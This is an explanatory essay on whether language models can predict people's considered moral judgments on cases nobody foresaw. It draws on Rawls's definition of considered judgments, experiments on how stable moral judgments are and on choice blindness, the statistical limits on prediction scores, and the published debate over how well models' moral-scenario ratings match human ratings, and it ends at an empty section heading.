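# Whether AI systems can predict people's considered judgments on novel cases

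## What a considered judgment is and what it means to predict one

People who give instructions to an AI system cannot foresee every situation in which it will have to apply them. In an unforeseen situation, the system has to guess what they would want, ideally what they would want after thinking it over. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, gives an example. A business that has built a product on Claude instructs it to "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language," and a customer then writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and not thought of customers who speak other languages, or it may have wanted English regardless. Anthropic directs the model to consider what the business would most plausibly want, and suggests that if nothing else in the instructions helps, the model might reply formally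 in both languages.

The model usually cannot check with the business, because Anthropic tells it to assume, unless the context indicates otherwise, that whoever wrote the instructions is not in the conversation. So the model acts on a hypothetical endorsement, which is the approval the owner of the business would give to the bilingual reply if she considered it.

Careful drafting can shrink such gaps but not remove them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people often leave out what seems obvious to them when they make a request, so their omissions are not random. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's published rules for its models to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. It argues that greater intelligence would not fill the gaps by itself, because intelligence does not settle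 which trade-offs to make between values. That is a good argument about what a model should do, but it has less force against the claim that a model can predict people's judgments. Which trade-off a particular person would choose is a question of fact (if there is an answer at all), and a more capable model might well get it right more often.

### Rawls's definition

The best-known account of considered judgments comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) lists seven conditions. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain by it. The judge must first inquire carefully into the facts and give everyone concerned a fair hearing. The judge must feel certain of the verdict, and competent judges must have reached the same one on similar cases at other times and places. The judge must not have derived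 it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wanted to test principles against these judgments and the test would otherwise be circular. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, and preferably should not be especially difficult and should be likely to come up in ordinary life.

This last condition excludes all hypothetical cases, including most of the scenarios on which researchers test AI systems. Rawls preferred familiar problems because people have had a chance to reflect on them. He used unfamiliar cases later, to test principles that already reproduced the considered judgments of competent people. When applied to new and difficult cases, the principles have to yield results that nearly all competent judges accept after discussion. Rawls likened this to the demand that a scientific theory predict previously unknown facts. Predicting a judgment on a novel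 case works the same way. One starts from verdicts that people have already given, derives a verdict on a case they have not judged, and finds out whether they accept it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls gave a looser definition that does not mention hypothetical cases. Considered judgments are those people make under conditions favorable to deliberation, when the common excuses for a mistake do not apply. The people judging are not upset or frightened, have nothing to gain, and do not hesitate much over the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarizes these conditions as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly.

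A simpler definition works better for prediction. A considered judgment is a verdict that a person reaches after having time, relevant information and a chance to weigh opposing reasons. A snap judgment is one given within seconds, without further information or discussion. This definition drops the 1951 requirements of certainty and stability. An assistant that acts for one person needs to predict that person's verdict, even if others who have thought equally hard disagree. The 1951 definition would exclude such verdicts, because it counts none of the answers as considered judgments when competent judges split three ways on a question. Under the simpler definition, whether people would give the same answer again later (their test-retest consistency) is something to measure. Ordinary opinion surveys mostly do not collect considered judgments in this sense, since respondents answer without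 new information or discussion. Deliberative polls come closer, because they survey a random sample of citizens before and after the participants read balanced material, discuss it and question experts.

A person may revise even a considered judgment after further thought. In the process Rawls described, she weighs general principles against her judgments about cases and revises whichever she finds less credible until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* gives an example. People often blame others for traits that they could not have changed by choice, but when someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such traits, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule. In a narrow equilibrium, principles only smooth out the judgments that a person started with. To reach a wide one, she considers all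 the plausible principles and the arguments for them, and her views may change radically. She may also apply a principle to a question on which she had no earlier judgment and form a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moral questions raised by generative AI. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version. He also left open whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether the result depends on the starting point or the course of reflection.

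A predictor therefore has to choose how much reflection to assume. The owner might decide one thing after thinking about the French customer's message for ten minutes and another after studying every argument about language and fairness. An experimenter could collect only the first of these judgments.

### Novel to whom

"Novel" is ambiguous too. A case is new to the model when neither it nor anything close to it appeared in the training data. It is new to the person judging when she has never formed a view on it. A case can also be novel in the sense that the person who gave an instruction did not foresee it, even if it is familiar to everyone.

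The French message is like that. Questions about which language to use with a customer are common in the text models learn from, and quite possibly in the owner's own shop, but she did not have them in mind when she wrote the instruction. Trolley problems, in which one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, can be new to the person asked, but any model trained on a large part of the web has seen them many times. A survey question that researchers keep out of the training data is new to the model, but if it is about abortion, a respondent may have held the same opinion for thirty years.

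Success with one kind of novelty is thus weak evidence of success with another. A model that predicts answers to withheld survey questions can extend known opinions to unseen wording. Predicting how someone forms an opinion where she had none is a different task, and probably a harder one, because the result depends more on reflection. A model that predicts first reactions to trolley problems may be drawing on published results about them. Neither test involves an instruction, so neither shows whether a model would detect that its instruction did not cover a case. For example, an assistant that answered the French customer in English might never raise the question of what the owner wanted.

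### The average, the spread and the individual

A model can try to predict the average answer in a population, the share of people who give each answer, or one particular person's answer. Doing well on one can mean doing badly on another. Suppose 60 percent of a group would approve of some action, 40 percent would not, and the model has no information that distinguishes the two. If it predicts approval for everybody, it is right about 60 percent of individuals but misses the sizable minority who would not approve. If it predicts approval for a random 60 percent, it gets the shares right but is right about only 52 percent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

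The conflict also shows up in practice. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a review of the move from modeling populations to modeling individuals, notes that matching the spread of responses more closely can reduce accuracy on single responses. Much of the work on individuals uses simulated respondents, which are language models instructed to answer a survey as a described person. These include digital twins in particular, which are built from one real person's interview or earlier survey answers. One set of twins reached an accuracy of 0.717 on individual answers, or a normalized accuracy of 87.7 percent after dividing by people's own test-retest consistency, yet the twins' answers varied markedly less than people's do. On novel stimuli, twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of their human counterparts, at about 0.20 on average, and fell back toward the population mean. Such twins may still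 be useful to someone who wants the mean, but they are of little use to the people they are supposed to represent.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested separately how well language models predict individuals' answers and the spread of answers across a population. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and to the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in the wave they used. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the table was right about 58.9 percent of individuals and no model beat it. On the international questions, the models trailed the table by 11 to 22 percentage points. When asked for percentages instead of a single answer, the models came very close to the real spread of American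 opinion. But political views explained up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' simulated answers about confidence in banks, compared with about 1.5 percent among real Americans. The models were given only demographics, so these results don't show how well they would predict people's answers if given their own words.

A model can predict the average of people's responses correctly and still get their spread wrong. *Beyond Averages* (2026) examines purchasing decisions and finds that models reproduced people's preferences under different conditions reasonably well, but missed how much the quantities varied and how often people bought unusual amounts.

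In the French case, the target is one business. OpenAI describes its models' defaults as a best guess for when nobody has specified a preference. These defaults are closer to predictions about a population, because a single default has to serve everyone who hasn't stated a preference.

### Getting a prediction out of a language model

Researchers can have a model answer as a person would, or they can have it estimate how people answer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call these emulation and estimation, and suspect that much of the disagreement in the field comes from confusing them. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used both methods with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its researchers had the model emulate by telling it to pick one answer to a political question as a member of a given demographic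 group, and repeated each request twenty times to get a distribution of answers. They also had it estimate that distribution by asking directly for the percentage of the group that would pick each answer.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tried both methods on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. They used three pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and a post-trained version, trained further as an assistant. One of their measures of error, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted spread to match the real one. The results below are for the largest pair and for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model that the researchers tested only on estimation.

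| Model | Error when emulating | Error when estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |

Dividing the answers equally among the four options gives an error of 0.271, so on this measure the base model's emulation was no better than having no information. But it beat the equal split on a second measure, which penalizes near misses less. The post-trained models were worse emulators because their answers were too similar. They also made the differences between demographic groups about twice as large as they were.

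In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) also had people estimate the opinions of others. The average error was 0.250 for people and 0.204 for GPT-4. The researchers took little encouragement from GPT-4's lower error, because people are poor at predicting the opinions of the opposite political party.

An assistant facing the French message is estimating what the owner would want, which it can do without impersonating her, so poor results from emulation count only partly against it. The estimation results, however, are about shares of a population rather than a single person like her.

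Models can also be trained on human answers. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports that such training gives more accurate results than prompting alone. It finds that models can be good at identifying how preferences differ between people of different backgrounds even when they miss the exact distribution of preferences. The paper builds a training method on those differences and tests whether it carries over to questions and populations the model has not seen. Reward models are also trained on human judgments, using people's comparisons to learn to predict which of two AI answers people will prefer. If the people who supplied the training data gave snap judgments, the model learns to predict snap judgments rather than considered ones.

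### Correlation and average error

To score a prediction, we compare it with a recorded answer, called the ground truth. Two common scores can give very different impressions of the same model. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely predictions and human answers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a prediction and the human answer, in points on the answer scale.

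Suppose people rate five actions on a scale from −4 (entirely wrong) to 4 (entirely right), and their mean ratings are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A model predicts −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Each prediction is exactly twice the mean rating, so the correlation between them is a perfect 1. But the predictions are off by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average error of 1.2. A model that predicted 0 for every action would have the same average error, but its predictions would not show which actions people condemn.

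Which score matters depends on the use. An assistant that only has to pick the action people would rate higher could rely completely on the exaggerating model. An assistant that should go ahead only if approval is strong (3 or above) could not, because the model predicts 4 for an action that people rate at 2.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two sets of studies that compared effects in human experiments with effects in simulated ones. The correlations were roughly 0.85 and 0.5, and the models overestimated the size of the human effects in both sets. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) raises the same difficulty about legal judgments. Its earlier experiments tested whether models' ratings shift in the same direction as people's when a detail of the case changes, which doesn't establish that a rating of 4 means the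 same thing from a model as from a person. A further comparison, on contract disputes, therefore tests whether the levels of models' ratings are closer to those of laypeople or of lawyers. Policymakers who used such ratings would probably rely on the levels.

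## How stable people's own moral judgments are

Correlation and average error both compare a prediction with an answer a person gave on one occasion. If that person would have answered differently a week later, part of the error comes from them, and a better model could not remove it. Researchers estimate the size of that part by asking the same people the same question more than once.

### Ten sessions on who gets the kidney

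Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics to make these pairs harder to recognize. In the first study, the patients differed in years of life gained, number of children, drinking and past serious crimes. The second study used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity, and showed the recurring pairs twice per session. Excluding people who answered fewer than half of the 600 questions left 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

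They measured stability as the share of the time that a person made her more frequent choice between two patients. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80 percent stable, and the lowest possible value is 50 percent.

Where nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people almost never changed their answer, and stability was about 99 percent. In the second study, stability fell to between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on three contested pairs. In one of these pairs, one patient was underweight, would gain 10 years, had waited five and had an elderly dependent. The other was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no elderly dependents. The underweight patient got 53 percent of all the answers. The first study had only one pair that divided people, with a stability of 89.7 percent. Across the contested pairs in both studies, people departed from their usual answer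 about 10 to 14 percent of the time, though the paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 percent.

People differed a great deal in how stable their judgments were. On the contested pair in the first study, 12 of the 19 people gave the same answer every time, while four chose their usual patient less than 70 percent of the time. In the second study, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

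People were least stable on cases that were close calls for them. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each characteristic, then added up the weights for each patient. On the contested pairs, the smaller the gap between the two totals, the less stable the person was (a rank correlation of 0.54). Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, stability was no higher among answers that took nine seconds or more. On the contested pairs, people spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one. On the pair described above, for example, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual answer. A hard case could cause both the delay and the wavering, so the longer times don't show that thinking unsettles people. Even the slow answers took only seconds, so the experiment mostly measured the stability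 of snap judgments.

Some of the people who wavered may have been indifferent between the two patients, which raises the separate question of whether they had any verdict to predict. A model that guesses wrong about an indifferent person does not wrong that person, but as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients do care which of them is chosen.

The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' choices over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 79.6 percent of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time. The gap between these figures is not quite a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each single-session model learned from only 60 answers, while the comparison between people used models trained on all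 their sessions. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, session models still agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. This leaves about nine percentage points of the disagreement within a person to attribute to actual inconsistency.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested how unstable answers affect prediction. It analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions judging cases about kidney patients described by eight characteristics. Depending on the case, people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time. The researchers grouped people by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to each session. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the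 unstable group also got worse as the number of questions since training increased.

The steadier participants came to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two possible explanations: people got tired and fell back on what mattered most to them, or they were still working out what they thought. A system meant to follow considered judgments should discount the later answers if people were tired and prefer them if people were working out their views, but choices alone do not show which happened.

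### Whether people change their minds for reasons

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tried to find out why moral verdicts change. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which a character can sacrifice one person to save others, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. Six to eight days later, they repeated the questions with the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. About half of the ratings changed. On average, 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these moved by an average of 3.6 points. Reversals were least common (8 percent) for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs, and most common (20 percent) for diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers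 into a room with one.

In a third round, a week later, verdicts that had already reversed once were more likely than others to reverse again. If people had reversed them because they had found better reasons, the new verdicts should have lasted. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind on any of them, and these participants accounted for about 19 percent of the reversals. So reasons were a minor cause, although people are not very good at reporting why they changed their minds, and the researchers did not try to make anyone reflect.

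Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared sacrificial dilemmas with the items of two standard moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. This is evidence against the idea that answers to the dilemmas are unusually unstable because the scenarios are far-fetched. Careless answering in online surveys is harder to rule out as a cause of instability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people's moral judgments might be more stable in real life than in experiments like theirs.

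### Order, wording and expertise

People's moral judgments are unstable partly because they judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, even though the philosophers knew these types of cases. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Of those who first read about diverting a runaway boxcar onto one person, 62 percent later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of those who first read about pushing a man in front of the boxcar, 46 percent did.

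Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, found that asking people to reflect did not reduce order effects. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants as a whole rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The proportion who rated pushing and diverting as equally good or bad was 24 percent in one order and 45 percent in the other. Order affected philosophers who had reported a stable opinion beforehand, or expertise on these cases, as much as the rest.

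People told to reflect were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39 percent did, against 54 percent of the others), but their verdicts depended just as much on the order of the cases. This makes considered judgments hard to predict here, because quick answers are a poor guide to reflective ones, and the reflective ones are no more stable. However, the reflection was brief. Participants in the reflection group typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, and they neither discussed it nor learned anything new. The experiment did not test the effect of longer reflection or discussion.

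The result about principles did not replicate. In 2015, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the boxcar diverted first, and 62 percent did after seeing the cases in the other order, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. Only 66 of these philosophers were tested under conditions close to those of 2012 and did not already know the earlier research, too few to settle whether the original effect was real. The order effects on judgments about the cases themselves are better supported. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed them in philosophers.

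One could defend the philosophers by arguing that a shift need not be a mistake, because the first case may teach something about the second. That is plausible for a student who is new to the trolley problem, but less so for an ethicist who has taught both cases for years and could have answered from memory.

Wording also changes people's judgments. Among philosophers choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, 32 percent took the gamble when the options were worded as how many people would "be saved", and 79 percent did when they were worded as how many would "die". The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions differ in meaning. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the effect should then be just as strong in the second problem a person reads, and it was weaker there. Most such experiments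 compare different people who each see one version. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) instead tested four kinds of framing effect within the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

### Choice blindness

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed people's answers, whereas in the experiments so far people had changed their own answers without knowing it. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be permitted to monitor e-mail to fight crime. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the original statements came off the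 form and exposed reversed versions next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one, and three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People corrected more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed almost a third when their original rating was at the end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than others. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes another experiment, in which researchers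 altered three of each person's questionnaire answers. Participants corrected 61 percent of the alterations, but 72 percent of participants missed at least one.

Experimenters produce choice blindness by giving people a false record of their answers, so it is not evidence that opinions change by themselves. It may also leave the original opinion partly intact. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used political statements in Argentina and found that people were less confident about the altered answers even when they had not noticed the change. The procedure did not shift how people intended to vote, although it had in Sweden.

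The finding weakens one obvious way to check a prediction, which is to show it to the person and ask whether she agrees. Suppose an assistant tells the owner from the earlier example that she would have wanted a reply in both French and English, and she says yes and gives a good reason. Her answer may not show that the prediction was right, since many of Hall and colleagues' participants gave good reasons for a view they had just rejected. It would be safer to get her verdict before she sees the prediction.

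### The limit on correlation

These results put a limit on how well any model can score. Suppose X = T + E, where X is the answer a person gives on one occasion, T is her average answer over many occasions, and E is the passing departure from that average, which is unrelated to T. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variance that comes from lasting differences between people, var(T)/var(X). If the departures on two occasions are independent and have equal variance, reliability equals the correlation between the two sets of answers.

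A perfect predictor knows T for everybody but cannot know E. Since T and E are unrelated, the covariance of T and X is just var(T), and so

corr(T, X) = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(X)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √reliability

If answers have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect predictor would correlate with a single answer at 0.8. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average reliability of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas, which puts the limit at about 0.81. The dilemma with the least stable answers had a reliability of 0.55, which puts its limit at 0.74, so a model that correlates at 0.7 with individuals' answers to that dilemma would have little room to improve.

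If a single answer has a reliability of 0.64, asking each person twice and averaging the answers raises it to 0.78. The highest correlation a model could achieve with those answers then rises to 0.88. Averaging over a large group removes nearly all of the temporary variation in people's answers, so a model that predicts group means could achieve a correlation close to 1.

A model could beat the limit if it were given information about E. For example, if its input included which boxcar case a person had seen first, it could predict part of her departure from her usual answer. Its score would rise, but it would be no better at predicting what she thinks on reflection.

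### Normalized accuracy

Normalized accuracy corrects for unsteady answers by dividing a model's accuracy by people's test-retest consistency. Park and colleagues use it to score digital twins built from interviews. A value of 1 means that the model matches people's answers as often as they match their own on a retest, not that no model could do better.

Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a two-option question 88.7 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. The probability that two of her answers match, either because both are the usual one or because both are the other one, is 0.887² + 0.113², or about 0.80. A model that always predicts her usual answer is right 88.7 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.887/0.80, or about 1.11. This is above 1 because a retest compares two noisy answers, while the model's prediction is fixed and only her answer is noisy.

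| How often the person gives her usual answer | How often two of her answers agree | Normalized accuracy of always predicting the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 58% | 1.21 |
| 88.7% | 80% | 1.11 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

A model with a normalized accuracy of exactly 1 in the third row would be right 80 percent of the time, almost nine points below the highest accuracy possible. In the first row, where the person answers at random, a coin flip also scores 1. Averaging steady and unsteady people together can therefore make a model look more accurate than it is, and the result depends on the method of averaging. If a model is right 70 percent of the time about someone who never changes her answer and 50 percent of the time about someone who answers at random, the mean of the two ratios is 0.85, but the ratio of the two means is 0.80.

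Dividing accuracy by the share of times people give their usual answer would instead cap the score at 1. Boerstler and colleagues measured this share, but estimating it well takes many repetitions, and most surveys have at most two. Reporting accuracy and consistency separately requires no extra data and shows readers whether a high ratio comes from high accuracy or low consistency.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency also creates a problem for considered judgments, because it treats every change of answer as noise. Suppose 20 percent of people think a question over between two surveys and permanently change their minds, while everyone else gives the same answer. Consistency is then 80 percent. A model that repeats everyone's first answer is right about 80 percent of the second answers, so its normalized accuracy is 1, even though it is wrong about everyone who changed their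 mind on reflection.

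## Predicting how people rate moral scenarios

Most studies of moral scenarios have models predict a group's average rating, which changes little when individuals answer inconsistently. Researchers describe an action in a sentence or two, ask a few hundred people and a language model how right or wrong it is, and compare the model's rating with the people's average. The method is cheap and produces clear numbers, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how to interpret them.

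### The 2023 result and the first objections

In 2023, Danica Dillion and three colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the match held across ages and genders, and that many readers took it as a sign that models could stand in for human participants.

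Such a high correlation is easier to reach if most of the actions are plainly good or plainly bad. Schröder and colleagues reused 30 of the scenarios, and their American raters' average scores were all at least 1.9 points from neutral on a scale from −4 to 4, with 16 on the good side and 14 on the bad side. A model that gave one score to all the good actions and another to all the bad ones would correlate with these averages at 0.99. The four models in the study scored between 0.97 and 0.99. A near-perfect correlation on this set therefore shows that a model can distinguish good actions, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby, but it is little evidence of whether the model can rank two bad actions.

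Matthew Grizzard and colleagues objected that correlation ignores the size of the errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes their experiment, which compared the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model. The correlations were high, but the predictions clearly differed from people's average ratings on 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions more favorably than people did, and bad actions more harshly.

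The models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one gave nine different ratings and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference arises because an average over hundreds of people can land on almost any decimal, while a model that answers in whole or half points has few values to choose from. But when a model gives the same score to two actions that people rate differently, an assistant can't use those scores to predict which action people would prefer.

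Models did worse on dilemmas that divide people. In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues took 62 moral stories from four research papers and asked 25 people per story whether the action was permissible. They labeled a story ambiguous if the answers were close to evenly split, which was true of 29 stories. GPT-4 did best of the models tested, but it gave the right label (yes, no or ambiguous) for only about 42 percent of the stories. Labeling every story ambiguous would have been right for 47 percent. The stories all came from published papers, so some may well have been in GPT-4's training data, but if so, that did not help much. Nie and colleagues also found that the models gave different weight than people did to factors such as whether a death was a means to saving others or a side effect.

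### Changing the meaning but hardly the wording

Published scenarios may have appeared in models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Schröder and colleagues tried to get around this by rewriting their 30 scenarios with slight changes in wording that greatly altered the meaning. In one scenario, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him".

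The researchers had 374 Americans rate either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. They gave four models the same instructions and some examples of rated scenarios, and repeated each request ten times. One model, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million answers from participants in 160 psychology experiments.

| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating after rewording |
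|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, far more than any of the models. Their ratings of the original and reworded sentences correlated at 0.54, so a predictor that simply repeated the human rating of the original would have done about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than GPT-3.5. Llama and Centaur did a little better than such a predictor, so they probably picked up some of the change in meaning. Centaur's extra training on human answers made no visible difference.

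The correlation fell partly because people rated 28 of the 30 reworded scenarios within two points of neutral. Without two distant clusters of good and bad actions, errors of the same size lower the correlation much more. GPT-4o mini's average error also grew, from about 0.9 points on the original sentences to about 2.8 on the reworded ones. Answering 0 every time would have given an average error of only 1.1 on the reworded ones.

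Schröder and colleagues had expected this result. They argue that language models learn from sequences of words, so one can expect sensible answers to text that resembles the training text, but not necessarily to a case that resembles earlier ones only in meaning. They also cite a mathematical proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can learn, from observation alone, to respond as people do to every possible input. The proof shows that failures exist, but it does not show how common they are among the cases people actually meet, which is what matters to someone using an assistant.

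They also argue that researchers would have to check any simulation against human data, and could then just use the human data. This is a good reason not to replace the participants in an experiment, but it applies less to an assistant that has to act before it can ask anyone.

### Were the reworded scenarios fair?

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that several of the reworded scenarios made no sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. If people cannot tell what a sentence describes, their average rating of it means little, and failure to predict that rating is weak evidence against a model. When Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing each scenario was, Schröder's reworded scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with about 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how moral the actions in the reworded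 scenarios were. Schröder and colleagues had, however, warned their raters that some behaviors would seem bizarre and that these were not errors.

Dillion and colleagues then tested how much of the models' additional error on Schröder's reworded scenarios this confusion could explain. Averaged over four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the error was 1.08 points larger on those scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the difference to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for disagreement among raters as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

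That last figure supports the reply less strongly than it seems to. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with either no remaining difference or all of the original difference. The adjustment may also remove too much, because people disagree about morally contested sentences as well as confusing ones, and a model that does badly on contested cases has a real weakness. Dillion and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

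It is more informative to look at the sentences themselves. The table gives the average ratings of five scenarios before and after rewording.

| Original action | Reworded action | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Running on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
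| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbor gets in | Closing the elevator before an elderly mosquito gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

The mosquito and endangered tree scenarios support the complaint, but bad scenarios cannot be the main reason GPT-4o mini failed. It made its two largest errors, each of more than five points, on the prisoner and marathon scenarios, which anyone can understand. It also gave 3.81 to someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children, which people rated at −0.32.

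For a test of their own, Dillion and colleagues wrote a new version of 72 of the scenarios from 2023, varying how much the action helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was, and whether the agent meant to do it. The scenarios were rated by 727 people, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B (a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba) correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the new ones. The confidence interval for that difference, −0.04 to 0.20, is narrow enough to be evidence against a large drop in accuracy.

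GPT-4o mini did well on one set of rewritten scenarios and badly on another. These results are compatible because the studies rewrote the scenarios for different purposes. Schröder and colleagues kept the wording as close to the original as they could, so that a model relying on surface resemblance would go wrong. Dillion and colleagues let the wording change along with the meaning, so the wording may have helped the models. They also started from published scenarios, so their new ones closely resemble cases the models may have seen.

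The kind of failure Schröder found is more worrying for an assistant following instructions, because a case nobody foresaw often looks routine except for one detail, as when a customer's otherwise ordinary message arrives in French. It is unclear how much newer models still fail in this way. GPT-5, the most recent model in either study, dates from August 2025, and the 1.08-point difference is an average that also includes much older models.

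### How close is close enough?

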